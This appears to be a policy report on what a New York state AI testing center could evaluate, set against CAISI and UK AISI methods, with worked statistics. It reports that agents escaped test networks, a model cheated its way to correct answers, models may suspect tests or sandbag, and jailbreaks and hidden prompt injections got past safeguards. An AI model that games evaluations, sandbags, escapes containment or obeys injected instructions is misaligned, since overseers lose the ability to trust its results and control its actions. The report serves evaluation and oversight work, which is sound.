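Some tests depend on secret information. Testers judging whether a model could help a foreign state break into a power grid would benefit from knowing how that state has tried before. In the United States, only the federal government can grant the necessary security clearance, and applicants need either an agency to sponsor them or an employer with a contract that requires cleared staff. The investigation can take many months. Federal rules also generally limit clearances to US citizens, which would exclude many of the graduate students and postdocs who do the daily work in American computer science.

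CAISI can obtain security clearances through the Commerce Department, and the British government can vet UK AISI's civil servants. UK AISI also has national security leaders on its advisory board. The New York center would need a federal sponsor to obtain clearances, though some of its 80 researchers may already hold them through defense projects. The Air Force's computing and cybersecurity research laboratory in Rome, New York, about two hours' drive from Binghamton, would be a natural partner. Hochul presents the center as an answer to federal inaction, but this arrangement would require the cooperation of the administration she is criticizing.

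People with security clearances also need a suitable place to work. Intelligence agencies require a specially built room with controlled entry, protection against eavesdropping and no personal phones, and a federal official must approve it before anyone brings in the most sensitive material. The approval covers only that room, so if the center built one on Vestal Parkway and later moved to campus, it would have to build and certify another. Researchers in New York City or Rochester would have to travel to the room or find one nearer home, which would defeat much of the purpose of letting them stay where they are.

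Some specialist testing doesn't require a security clearance. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company worked with both bodies on the security of its systems. In that work, CAISI's testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, by combining ordinary software hacking with tricks that mislead the AI model. Few people have both skills, but a university could teach them.

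Biology is harder to test. Any competent biologist can check a model's textbook knowledge, but it is more important to find out whether the model can help someone who is stuck halfway through growing a dangerous virus. Only people who have done closely related laboratory work can write good questions about that or grade the answers. A detailed set of questions and correct answers would itself be useful to an attacker, so the center couldn't keep it on a shared university drive.

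New York has some of these people. Mount Sinai, a member of Empire AI, has a strong virology department, and the state health department runs a high-containment laboratory in Albany. Their staff could probably grade a test of general laboratory skill if the center paid for their time. They are less likely to know where real weapons programs failed and how those programs eventually overcame the problem. Governments keep most of that knowledge secret, and a tester without it may spend weeks measuring how much a model helps with a step that was not difficult.

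## How national institutes test a model, step by step

Knowing where real weapons programs got stuck helps testers decide what to measure at the start of a test. CAISI and UK AISI follow broadly the same procedure. They choose a harm, write tasks that represent it and find a baseline. They then draw out the model's best performance in a closed environment, score the results, estimate the uncertainty and report. A mistake at any step can distort the final number, and readers usually can't detect it from the number alone.

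### From a harm to a set of tasks

Testers begin with a specific harm and describe how it would happen. To steal a company's data, for example, an attacker has to get into the network, take control of a machine, move from there to others and reach the files. Testers then ask at which stage an AI model would most help someone who would otherwise fail. The common mistake is to test whatever is easiest, such as textbook knowledge of virology. Models can get near-perfect exam scores even when people who use them do no better in the laboratory than people without them.

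UK AISI tests hacking at two scales. Its narrow tasks each measure a particular skill, at four levels of difficulty. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", appears in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps.

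Testers can save work by using a public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. But developers train models on much of the internet, so a model may already have seen the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Contamination shows when a model does well on a public benchmark and much worse on a private one that tests a similar skill.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains a possible example of contamination. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark that asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The gap grew from about 6 points to 36. Contamination could explain this, but PortBench may also be harder, and a harder test spreads models further apart.

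### Choosing a baseline

A score of 40% is hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is human performance. For example, UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Another baseline is an earlier model that people have used for months, since testers have some idea of what its use has and hasn't led to.

The most direct comparison is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without it. The method is still unsettled. On 24 November CAISI opened a draft guide for public comment, with a deadline of 22 February (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

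The most common mistake in uplift studies is recruiting too few people. Suppose 40 novices attempt a laboratory task using only the internet and 8 succeed, while 14 of another 40 succeed with a model's help. The success rates are 20% and 35%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +34 percentage points. The model may have helped a great deal or not at all. A report of "no significant uplift" would be accurate, but many readers would wrongly take it to mean that the model is safe. If the testers publish the interval, readers can see from its width how uncertain the result is.

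### Getting the model's best performance

Both institutes use Inspect, an evaluation toolkit that UK AISI wrote and anyone can download for free. It gives a model a task, passes the model's commands to tools, records what happens and scores the outcome. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI used Inspect's standard agent, a program that lets the model reason, run a command, read the output and try again. CAISI also rebuilt a hacking benchmark developed elsewhere to run in Inspect. Sharing software makes it easier for institutes to repeat each other's work. In June 2026, UK AISI announced that it was releasing more of its testing software.

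Testers have to decide how long a model may keep trying. CAISI gave each model a budget of one million weighted tokens on its set of hacking challenges. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 23% of a token, and every token it reads, whether new or reread, adds another 2%. An agent that wrote 400,000 tokens and read 18.5 million, one million of them new, would use up the budget (400,000 + 230,000 + 370,000). With these weights, an agent can reread its notes without using much of its budget. A model might score higher with a larger budget, so a result applies only to the budget used.

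The usual mistake in elicitation is to accept the first score. A small change in the setup can reveal the mistake by raising the score. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics problems when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on one science and one mathematics benchmark. A mismatch would have pointed to a configuration mistake. CAISI couldn't run this check for hacking because Z.ai had published no hacking scores.

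Refusals can also lower a capability score. CAISI therefore tested the American models without their system-level safeguards, which are protections around a model, such as filters that block certain requests. The models could still refuse requests because of their training, so the scores may understate what they can do.

### Keeping the model contained

In a hacking test, the tester gives a capable model attack tools, tells it to break in, and has to keep its attacks within the test network. Agents from the largest developers have already escaped such networks, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) adds that independent researchers have disclosed similar incidents. NIST has since published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

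Testers often wrongly assume that an environment is closed because nobody has seen a model leave it. They discover the error when network records show traffic to an address outside the test, or when the model gives a correct answer it could not have found inside. By then, the model may have harmed people who never agreed to take part.

Every tester is therefore responsible for containment, including a university that only downloads a free model. Containment requires at least an isolated network with no real passwords on it, a person who watches the run and can stop it, and a plan for whom to call if something gets out.

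### Scoring

Hacking tasks are comparatively easy to score because the model either retrieves the hidden file or doesn't, but it can get the right result without showing the skill being tested. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a test of this Z.ai model by Irregular, a private testing company. According to NIST, CAISI also has a research post on cheating in agent evaluations. Cheating inflates a capability score, and testers can detect it by reading the records of successful runs as carefully as those of failed ones.

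Written answers to dangerous questions are harder to score. CAISI uses other AI models to check whether an answer fully complied with the request and to count how many of the relevant keywords it contains. The biology version of this test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model could get an alarming score with detailed but wrong answers. A testing body with access to specialists can catch this by having them check a sample of the answers.

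### Estimating uncertainty

GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of CAISI's 285 hacking challenges, and CAISI put the standard error at 2.9 percentage points. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives the same figure, since √(0.393 × 0.607/285) = 0.029. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 34% to 45%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.4% with a standard error of 3.0. The two models are 9.1 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is √(2.9<sup>2</sup> + 3.0<sup>2</sup>), or about 4.2 points. The gap is slightly more than two standard errors, just enough to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. The same gap on a set a quarter of the size would have been inconclusive.

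These ranges describe performance on a particular set of tasks. NIST guidance that Smith summarizes distinguishes this "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on similar questions in general. For example, all 41 tasks in ExploitBench, the hacking benchmark that CAISI rebuilt in Inspect, concern flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model's score on them could be precise and still be a poor guide to its ability to attack a hospital's records system. Anyone who treats the published range as a measure of general hacking ability may find that the model scores outside it on a new set of tasks.

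### What a clean result proves

If a tester makes 300 independent attempts to get a forbidden answer from a model and none succeeds, the model's safeguards could still fail about 1% of the time.

The calculation that gave a limit of about 3% after 100 straight refusals works for any number of attempts. The upper 95% bound is the failure rate *p* at which the model would have a 5% chance of refusing all *n* attempts. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 straight refusals, the bound is about 1%.

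One percent may be too high for a popular product. If customers made a million such attempts, 10,000 could succeed. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 attempts in a row without a success.

Testers often make the mistake of counting attempts as independent when they are not. A tester might write ten prompts and run each 30 times. If the model always responds to the same prompt in the same way, the tester has effectively made ten attempts, and the bound is about 26%. Real models fall between this case and full independence. Statisticians estimate the effective number of attempts as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number of repeats per prompt and *ρ* measures how closely the repeats agree. With *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.2, the 300 attempts count as about 44 independent ones, and the bound is about 7%.

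A report that gives a failure rate of 0% without the number of different prompts leaves readers unable to work out any of this.

### Reporting the result

A useful report includes the model version, safeguards, tools, budget and number of attempts. Testers have no settled standard for such reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in early 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices were only starting to emerge.

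A common mistake is to publish a score with too little detail for anyone to explain why a later score differs. In CAISI's July report, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. In CAISI's joint report with UK AISI two weeks later, the same model scored 24% on the same benchmark. Neither report explains the difference, though the conclusions don't depend on it.

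CAISI handled a similar problem better in December 2025, when it measured how closely models' answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It had added questions since its previous report, and NIST warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published the most about models it could test without asking their developers. For example, it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers it controlled.

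The series began in September 2025, when CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models scored higher on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.

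In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes it as the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed until then. GLM-5.2 overtook it within months. This table gives some of the scores from the GLM-5.2 report, in percent.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
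|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on V8) | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing code) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

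The science and mathematics benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate these models. GLM-5.2 scored well below the American models on the harder tests, and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench.

CAISI turns scores like these into a lag in months with item response theory, a method from the study of human exams. The method gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>). CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which for the overall ranking came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has even odds on a task, a model 400 points above it succeeds about 91% of the time.

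By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A single scale makes models easy to compare, but it can't show when a model is unusually good at one kind of task and poor at another.

CAISI set up GLM-5.2 as an office assistant and tested whether attackers could hijack it by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

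GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, where it had to develop a working attack and nobody stated a malicious purpose. A tester who tried only the 30 requests would have concluded that its safeguards against hacking were fairly good.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and later released its weights. CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September, and several other testers also studied it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of those techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, so its comparison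 needs outside confirmation more than CAISI's assessment does.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on 30 October. The institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Because anyone can download the model's weights, testers in different countries can check one another's results.

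### Whether the comparisons are fair

CAISI and its superiors have presented this work partly as a contest between countries. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the 2025 results as evidence that DeepSeek trailed in performance, cost, security and adoption. MeriTalk quoted Lutnick calling the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI".

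The framing affects some of the measurements as well as the publicity. The talking-points test covers only the Chinese government's claims, so a model that readily repeated the US government's claims would still score well. The test can detect Chinese influence, but it can't show which model is the most even-handed.

The safeguard tests raise a harder problem because CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with filters around them, but ran the Chinese models without any added filters. That comparison is reasonable for a business deciding whether to host GLM-5.2 itself, but less fair as a comparison of the companies, because Z.ai might add filters on its own service. CAISI disclosed the difference and warned that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results, but a reader who sees only the headline won't know this.

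The capability scores are more credible. CAISI published the test setup and the uncertainty in the scores, and it reported that GLM-5.2 resisted attacks, a finding that a hostile evaluator could have left out. A bigger weakness is that the series has no equivalent reports on American models, which appear mainly for comparison.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The two institutes tested unreleased American models together in 2024. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

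Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress toward a working attack. The final stage is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. Kimi K3 didn't reach that stage in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

The institutes also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of the ten attempts.

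One success in ten attempts gives a very uncertain success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 45%. It still answers the main question by showing that the model can attack a small, poorly defended network from start to finish once it has initial access. The best closed models completed the range in six and seven attempts out of ten, but ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better.

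UK AISI's name on the report is some evidence that politics alone doesn't explain CAISI's low ranking of Chinese models. But the comparison with frontier models required help from American companies, because the institutes tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards off, and only the companies could provide them in that form. Someone without an agreement with those companies could repeat the tests of the Chinese models but not the comparison with the American ones.

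### UK AISI's tests with the companies' help

UK AISI has done more of its work under agreements with developers. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined results on hacking, chemistry, biology and safeguards.

In biology and chemistry, UK AISI found that models' knowledge had gone well beyond PhD level. It also found that agents with tools such as search and code execution were increasingly useful for parts of biological design, according to techUK, a British technology trade body. The second finding is more informative about risk because using tools to produce a design is closer to real work than answering an exam question, though someone would still have to make the design work in a laboratory.

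To test safeguards, UK AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around a model's rules on most questions. The time rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system.

These times are for skilled testers who start from nothing. A beginner would need longer to discover the same trick, but would need hardly any time if somebody had already posted it online.

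By 2026, AI models had become much less likely to fail UK AISI's hacking tests. Four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, one of the institute's test ranges, before Kimi K3 did. A range that the best models usually complete can't measure the limits of their abilities, so the institute will need harder ones.

UK AISI also tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November 2026, although Anthropic had withheld two earlier models from the institute that autumn.

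### The limits of the tests

The institutes acknowledge several gaps between their tests and real conditions. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that was built in on purpose, so completing it does not show that a model could break into a well-run bank. The safeguard results for GLM-5.2, by contrast, underestimate how easily someone could misuse the model, because CAISI tried only prompts and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

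Alignment evaluations test how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will deceive its user or sabotage a task when it has the chance. A newer difficulty with these tests is **evaluation awareness**, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

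The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model was certain it was being tested, or that it behaved better because it suspected a test. But a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same good result as a trustworthy one.

Testers could lose much of the evidence from a clean result if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent scenarios. Taken at face value, this puts the upper bound on its rate of bad behavior at 0.3%. If the model considered in 960 of them that it might be in a test, only 40 show no sign of suspicion, and the bound from those 40 is about 7%. Even that may be too low, because the model could have suspected a test without writing it down.

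Capability evaluations are less affected when a model suspects a test. A model that completes a 32-step attack has shown that it can, whatever it suspected. Failures are harder to trust because a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can look for signs of this, such as a model solving hard problems but failing easier ones of the same kind. Safeguard evaluations fall in between, because a separate filter isn't affected by what the model suspects, but the model's own refusals could be stricter in a test than with a customer.

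UK AISI's researchers expect oversight to remain difficult. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis to assess how oversight may change. It distinguishes between auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterward. If audits become less reliable, oversight will have to rely more on monitoring and investigation, which both depend on records that usually only the company running the model has.

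## What a state center can realistically evaluate

Even without companies' internal records, the New York center can test a lot. This table sorts its possible work by whose permission it needs.

| Work | Access | Skill and cost | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feasible now** | | | |
| Open-weight models | A download | AI researchers; shared computing | Strong, since licenses usually allow research |
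| Chatbots and other public products | Ordinary accounts | Psychologists, doctors and patient testers; mostly staff time | Fair, since terms of use forbid some methods |
| AI that state agencies buy | The agency's permission | Statisticians and people who know the service; modest | Strong if the contract allows testing |
| Companies' published safety tests | Accounts and published methods | Evaluation engineers; low | Fair, for the same reason as public products |
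| New measurement methods | Mostly open weights | Researchers; moderate | Strong |
| **Feasible with an agreement or new law** | | | |
| Pre-release and safeguards-off tests | The developer's consent | An experienced team and secure systems; high | A contract, or a law New York doesn't have |
| Framework checks for DIGIT | Published texts, plus any filings DIGIT shares | Evaluators and lawyers; low | DIGIT's discretion under the RAISE Act |
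| **Better left to national bodies** | | | |
| Classified threats and secret weapons data | Federal secrets | Cleared specialists; high | Federal law controls it |
| Models used only inside companies | The company's own systems | An experienced team; high | No state right of access |

### Open-weight models

Small tests of open-weight models can be very cheap. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran DeepSeek's R1 on their own machines and gave it 50 random requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. Their automated jailbreak worked on all 50, which puts the true rate for such requests above about 94%. Against OpenAI's o1-preview, it worked on 26%. The researchers estimated the cost at under $50. Both models are long out of date, but the center could repeat the test within days of any new release.

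CAISI already tests the leading Chinese models for hacking ability. New York would add more by studying what happens after a release, when other people retrain the weights and pass on altered copies. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a related project involving UK AISI and the University of Oxford, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a model's training data, then tried to teach the model that material. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens. It could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so this protection is weaker if the model can search the web.

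A state consortium could afford an experiment like that. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 550 billion tokens, so each took roughly 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A group of 64 H100 processors running at 40% of their peak speed would need about ten days to train one.

### Chatbots as New Yorkers use them

CBS News also lists privacy among the center's research questions. People encounter privacy leaks and manipulation in ordinary products, and CAISI and UK AISI don't focus mainly on these problems.

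New York also has a law that makes some of these tests immediately useful. Since November 2025, operators of AI companions (chatbots that simulate a friendship or romance) have had to maintain a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. A tester can check these reminders by opening an account and timing a long conversation. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations.

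Testing how chatbots respond to suicidal users takes more care. In a study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky each question was to answer. None of the chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, but all were inconsistent on the medium-risk ones. The same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and then sent 60 harmful prompts to the model behind ChatGPT, 20 times each. It judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful.

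These results are compatible because McBain's team asked single, direct questions, while the campaigners used pretexts such as needing the answer for a presentation. The campaigners also collected the 1,200 responses through OpenAI's interface for software developers, which may lack protections that the app has. A center that wants to know what a teenager would see has to test the app itself, and much of that work is manual. If a conversation takes 15 minutes, 1,000 conversations take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work for one person.

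Researchers have measured manipulation too. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps in 2025. In more than a third, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. One app, Flourish, never did this, which suggests the behavior is a design choice a company could change.

A tester can find privacy leaks by recording what a product sends over the network. In 2025, researchers from the University of California, Davis, University College London and an Italian university did this with AI assistants that run in a web browser. They found that one, Merlin, collected what users typed into web forms. This work needs network engineers rather than a supercomputer, and Binghamton could start it with its current staff.

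Universities are especially well placed to test how well people do when they use chatbots, because they have ethics boards and experience recruiting volunteers. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used whatever source they liked. An exam-style benchmark would not have shown this gap because it tests the model alone.

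A company's terms may prohibit researchers from giving a false age, so the center should ask for written permission here too. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies asking them to let academics and others test products before release and publish the results without company approval. The letter doesn't bind the companies, but the center could cite it.

### AI that state agencies buy

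Hochul can order state agencies to open their AI systems to the center, which she can't do with OpenAI. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's April 2025 audit of AI at four agencies documented the need for evaluation. None of the four periodically reviewed its systems for accuracy or fairness, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). The prison department had no plan to measure the errors of software that monitors prisoners' phone calls. The Department of Motor Vehicles disputed parts of the audit and said it did test the system that reads its documents. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* reported that DiNapoli also called for more training, guidance and oversight.

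Even a low error rate in call monitoring can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose software scans 100,000 calls, 100 of which concern a crime. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff get 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. The vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, although about 92% of the alerts would be wrong.

The state doesn't have a complete list of what to test. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies appeared in the state's first AI inventory, which listed 19 programs. The inventory omits the facial recognition that the motor vehicles department has used since 2010 and the AI chatbots used by at least seven county social services departments. The state's technology office has not independently validated the entries. In June 2026 it also dropped a rule that would have required some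 agencies to assess risks jointly with it, so agencies now largely assess their own. The office's director, Dru Rai, told legislators that the agencies "are responsible for taking the risk".

The center might begin by testing Eightfold, a hiring platform that the state Labor Department uses to match people with jobs. According to Zou, Eightfold faces a lawsuit over potentially illegal screening. The department says it completed a risk assessment. The center could run its own test by submitting matched applications that differ only in details suggesting race, sex or age, and comparing the recommendations.

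Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics used this method in 2025. He took care records for 617 people, swapped the gender in each, and had AI models summarize both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's open-weight model Gemma tended to describe men's needs as more serious than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. These results would help a council choose between the models, and the study didn't need either company's cooperation.

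A test for one agency doesn't need to be large. With 400 past cases and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. But if the center splits those cases into two groups of 200, it can only reliably detect a difference in error rates of more than about 6 points, so fairness tests need more cases than accuracy tests. Somebody at the agency also has to establish the right answer in every case.

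Few public bodies check how often an AI tool is wrong before they buy it. In Pennsylvania's year-long trial of ChatGPT, which ended in 2025, 175 state employees reported saving an average of 95 minutes on days they used it. Their estimate doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong. New York City did even less testing before it launched its official chatbot for businesses, which journalists at The Markup found in 2024 was telling employers they could take workers' tips. Labor lawyers would probably have caught the problem by questioning the chatbot for a few days before launch.

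New York City remains a possible partner. Its new Office of Algorithmic Accountability will analyze the tools that city agencies use. The office was due by June 2026 and had six budgeted positions, but it had announced no work by September, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). An office of that size will need outside help with technical tests.

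A vendor's license with the state may still forbid testing or publishing the results, and an agency can't waive someone else's trade secret protection. The state can write permission for both testing and publication into new contracts, but the center may have to wait for old ones to expire.

### Repeating published tests and improving the methods

Outsiders can sometimes check a company's published safety score with a paid account. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, did this for a capability score in 2025. OpenAI had announced that its o3 model solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had written. Epoch AI tested the version on sale and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed, so it hadn't necessarily misreported anything. But a customer who relied on OpenAI's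 figure would have expected too much of the product.

The center could run the same check on safety scores, where a mistake could do people more harm. It could write new requests like those behind a company's reported refusal rate and see whether the product refuses as often. Sometimes it would fail to reproduce a figure because the company hadn't described its method well enough. Those failures would be worth publishing too, because DIGIT can consider new reporting rules.

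Better methods may be the center's most lasting contribution. In a 2025 review of 445 AI benchmarks, Bean and a larger group that included UK AISI staff found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A good academic department can fix that kind of problem without any company's help, and other testers could adopt the methods that work. The center could also study Wing's question about swarms of AI agents, since researchers can run hundreds of copies of an open-weight model together, change one condition at a time, and see when the group starts to do harm.

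### Work that needs an agreement or a new law

Being based at a university doesn't prevent a center from testing models before release. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and saw some of the model's written reasoning. METR had no legal powers, but it had a small specialized team and a record of similar tests. In return for access, METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve its report, a condition that a public center shouldn't accept.

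The New York center would have to build up to testing models with their safeguards off. It has no record of testing frontier models, and it would need secure storage, restricted accounts and staff who can work to a company's schedule. Successfully testing the safeguards of a product already on sale would be the most convincing evidence that the center could handle more. If the legislature passed the RAISE Act 2.0 with guaranteed access for examiners, the center would no longer depend on a company's goodwill, but it would still need the staff.

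Checking safety frameworks is much cheaper. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", and the center could help DIGIT turn that into a common checklist. A reviewer would then compare each company's promises with its transparency report for each new model. If a company promised a test but didn't report one, DIGIT should ask it why.

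Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, have shown that outsiders can evaluate AI companies' safety frameworks from published documents. In late 2025 they scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria came partly from long-established safety practices in other industries, so the low scores also reflect a demanding standard.

The center can check published frameworks on its own initiative, but doing so on DIGIT's behalf, with any confidential filings, still depends on DIGIT.

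### Work for national bodies

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for leaving evaluation to the federal government. US law treats much information about their design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US arsenal, described a filter they had developed to tell dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. In a test on more than 300 artificial prompts, it flagged 94.8% of the dangerous ones and none of the harmless ones. The agency could supply warning signs without revealing the secrets behind them, whereas Binghamton has no equivalent knowledge to offer.

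The center plans to recruit in biosecurity, but it should leave detailed tests of weapons production to the national bodies. Its researchers could instead study how AI helps detect outbreaks, or whether a model gives sound advice on ordinary laboratory safety.

Models that companies use only internally are hard to evaluate, more because of limited access than secrecy. A tester would have to work inside the company and learn how its staff use the model, which neither a customer account nor the RAISE Act allows. If DIGIT shares companies' summaries of their internal risk assessments, the center can look for contradictions between quarters, but it can't check the summaries against the model.

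### Duplication, conflicting tests and slow results

New York's center has good reason to repeat selected CAISI tests, because small differences in setup can change evaluation results. Copying CAISI's whole program would be harder to justify, since it would leave the state's experts less time for work nobody has tried. CAISI's work on Chinese models would particularly benefit from an American tester that doesn't answer to the commerce secretary. If Binghamton got similar results for GLM-5.3, readers would have less reason to suspect that politics had influenced CAISI's findings, and if the results differed, both bodies could look for the cause in the records.

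National priorities also change. A subject that ministers have dropped, such as bias, doesn't become harmless, and professors can keep studying it.

CIO Dive reported that technology companies already complain about a patchwork of state laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws. University tests add little to that burden, since companies can ignore them. But if states wrote different tests into their contracts, a vendor selling one benefits chatbot to ten states could face ten sets of questions and pass only some of them, perhaps because of small differences in grading. States could avoid this by sharing a core test and adding only questions about their own laws.

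Bias tests could attract more federal hostility than other work. According to CIO Dive, Trump's order named Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as a problem.

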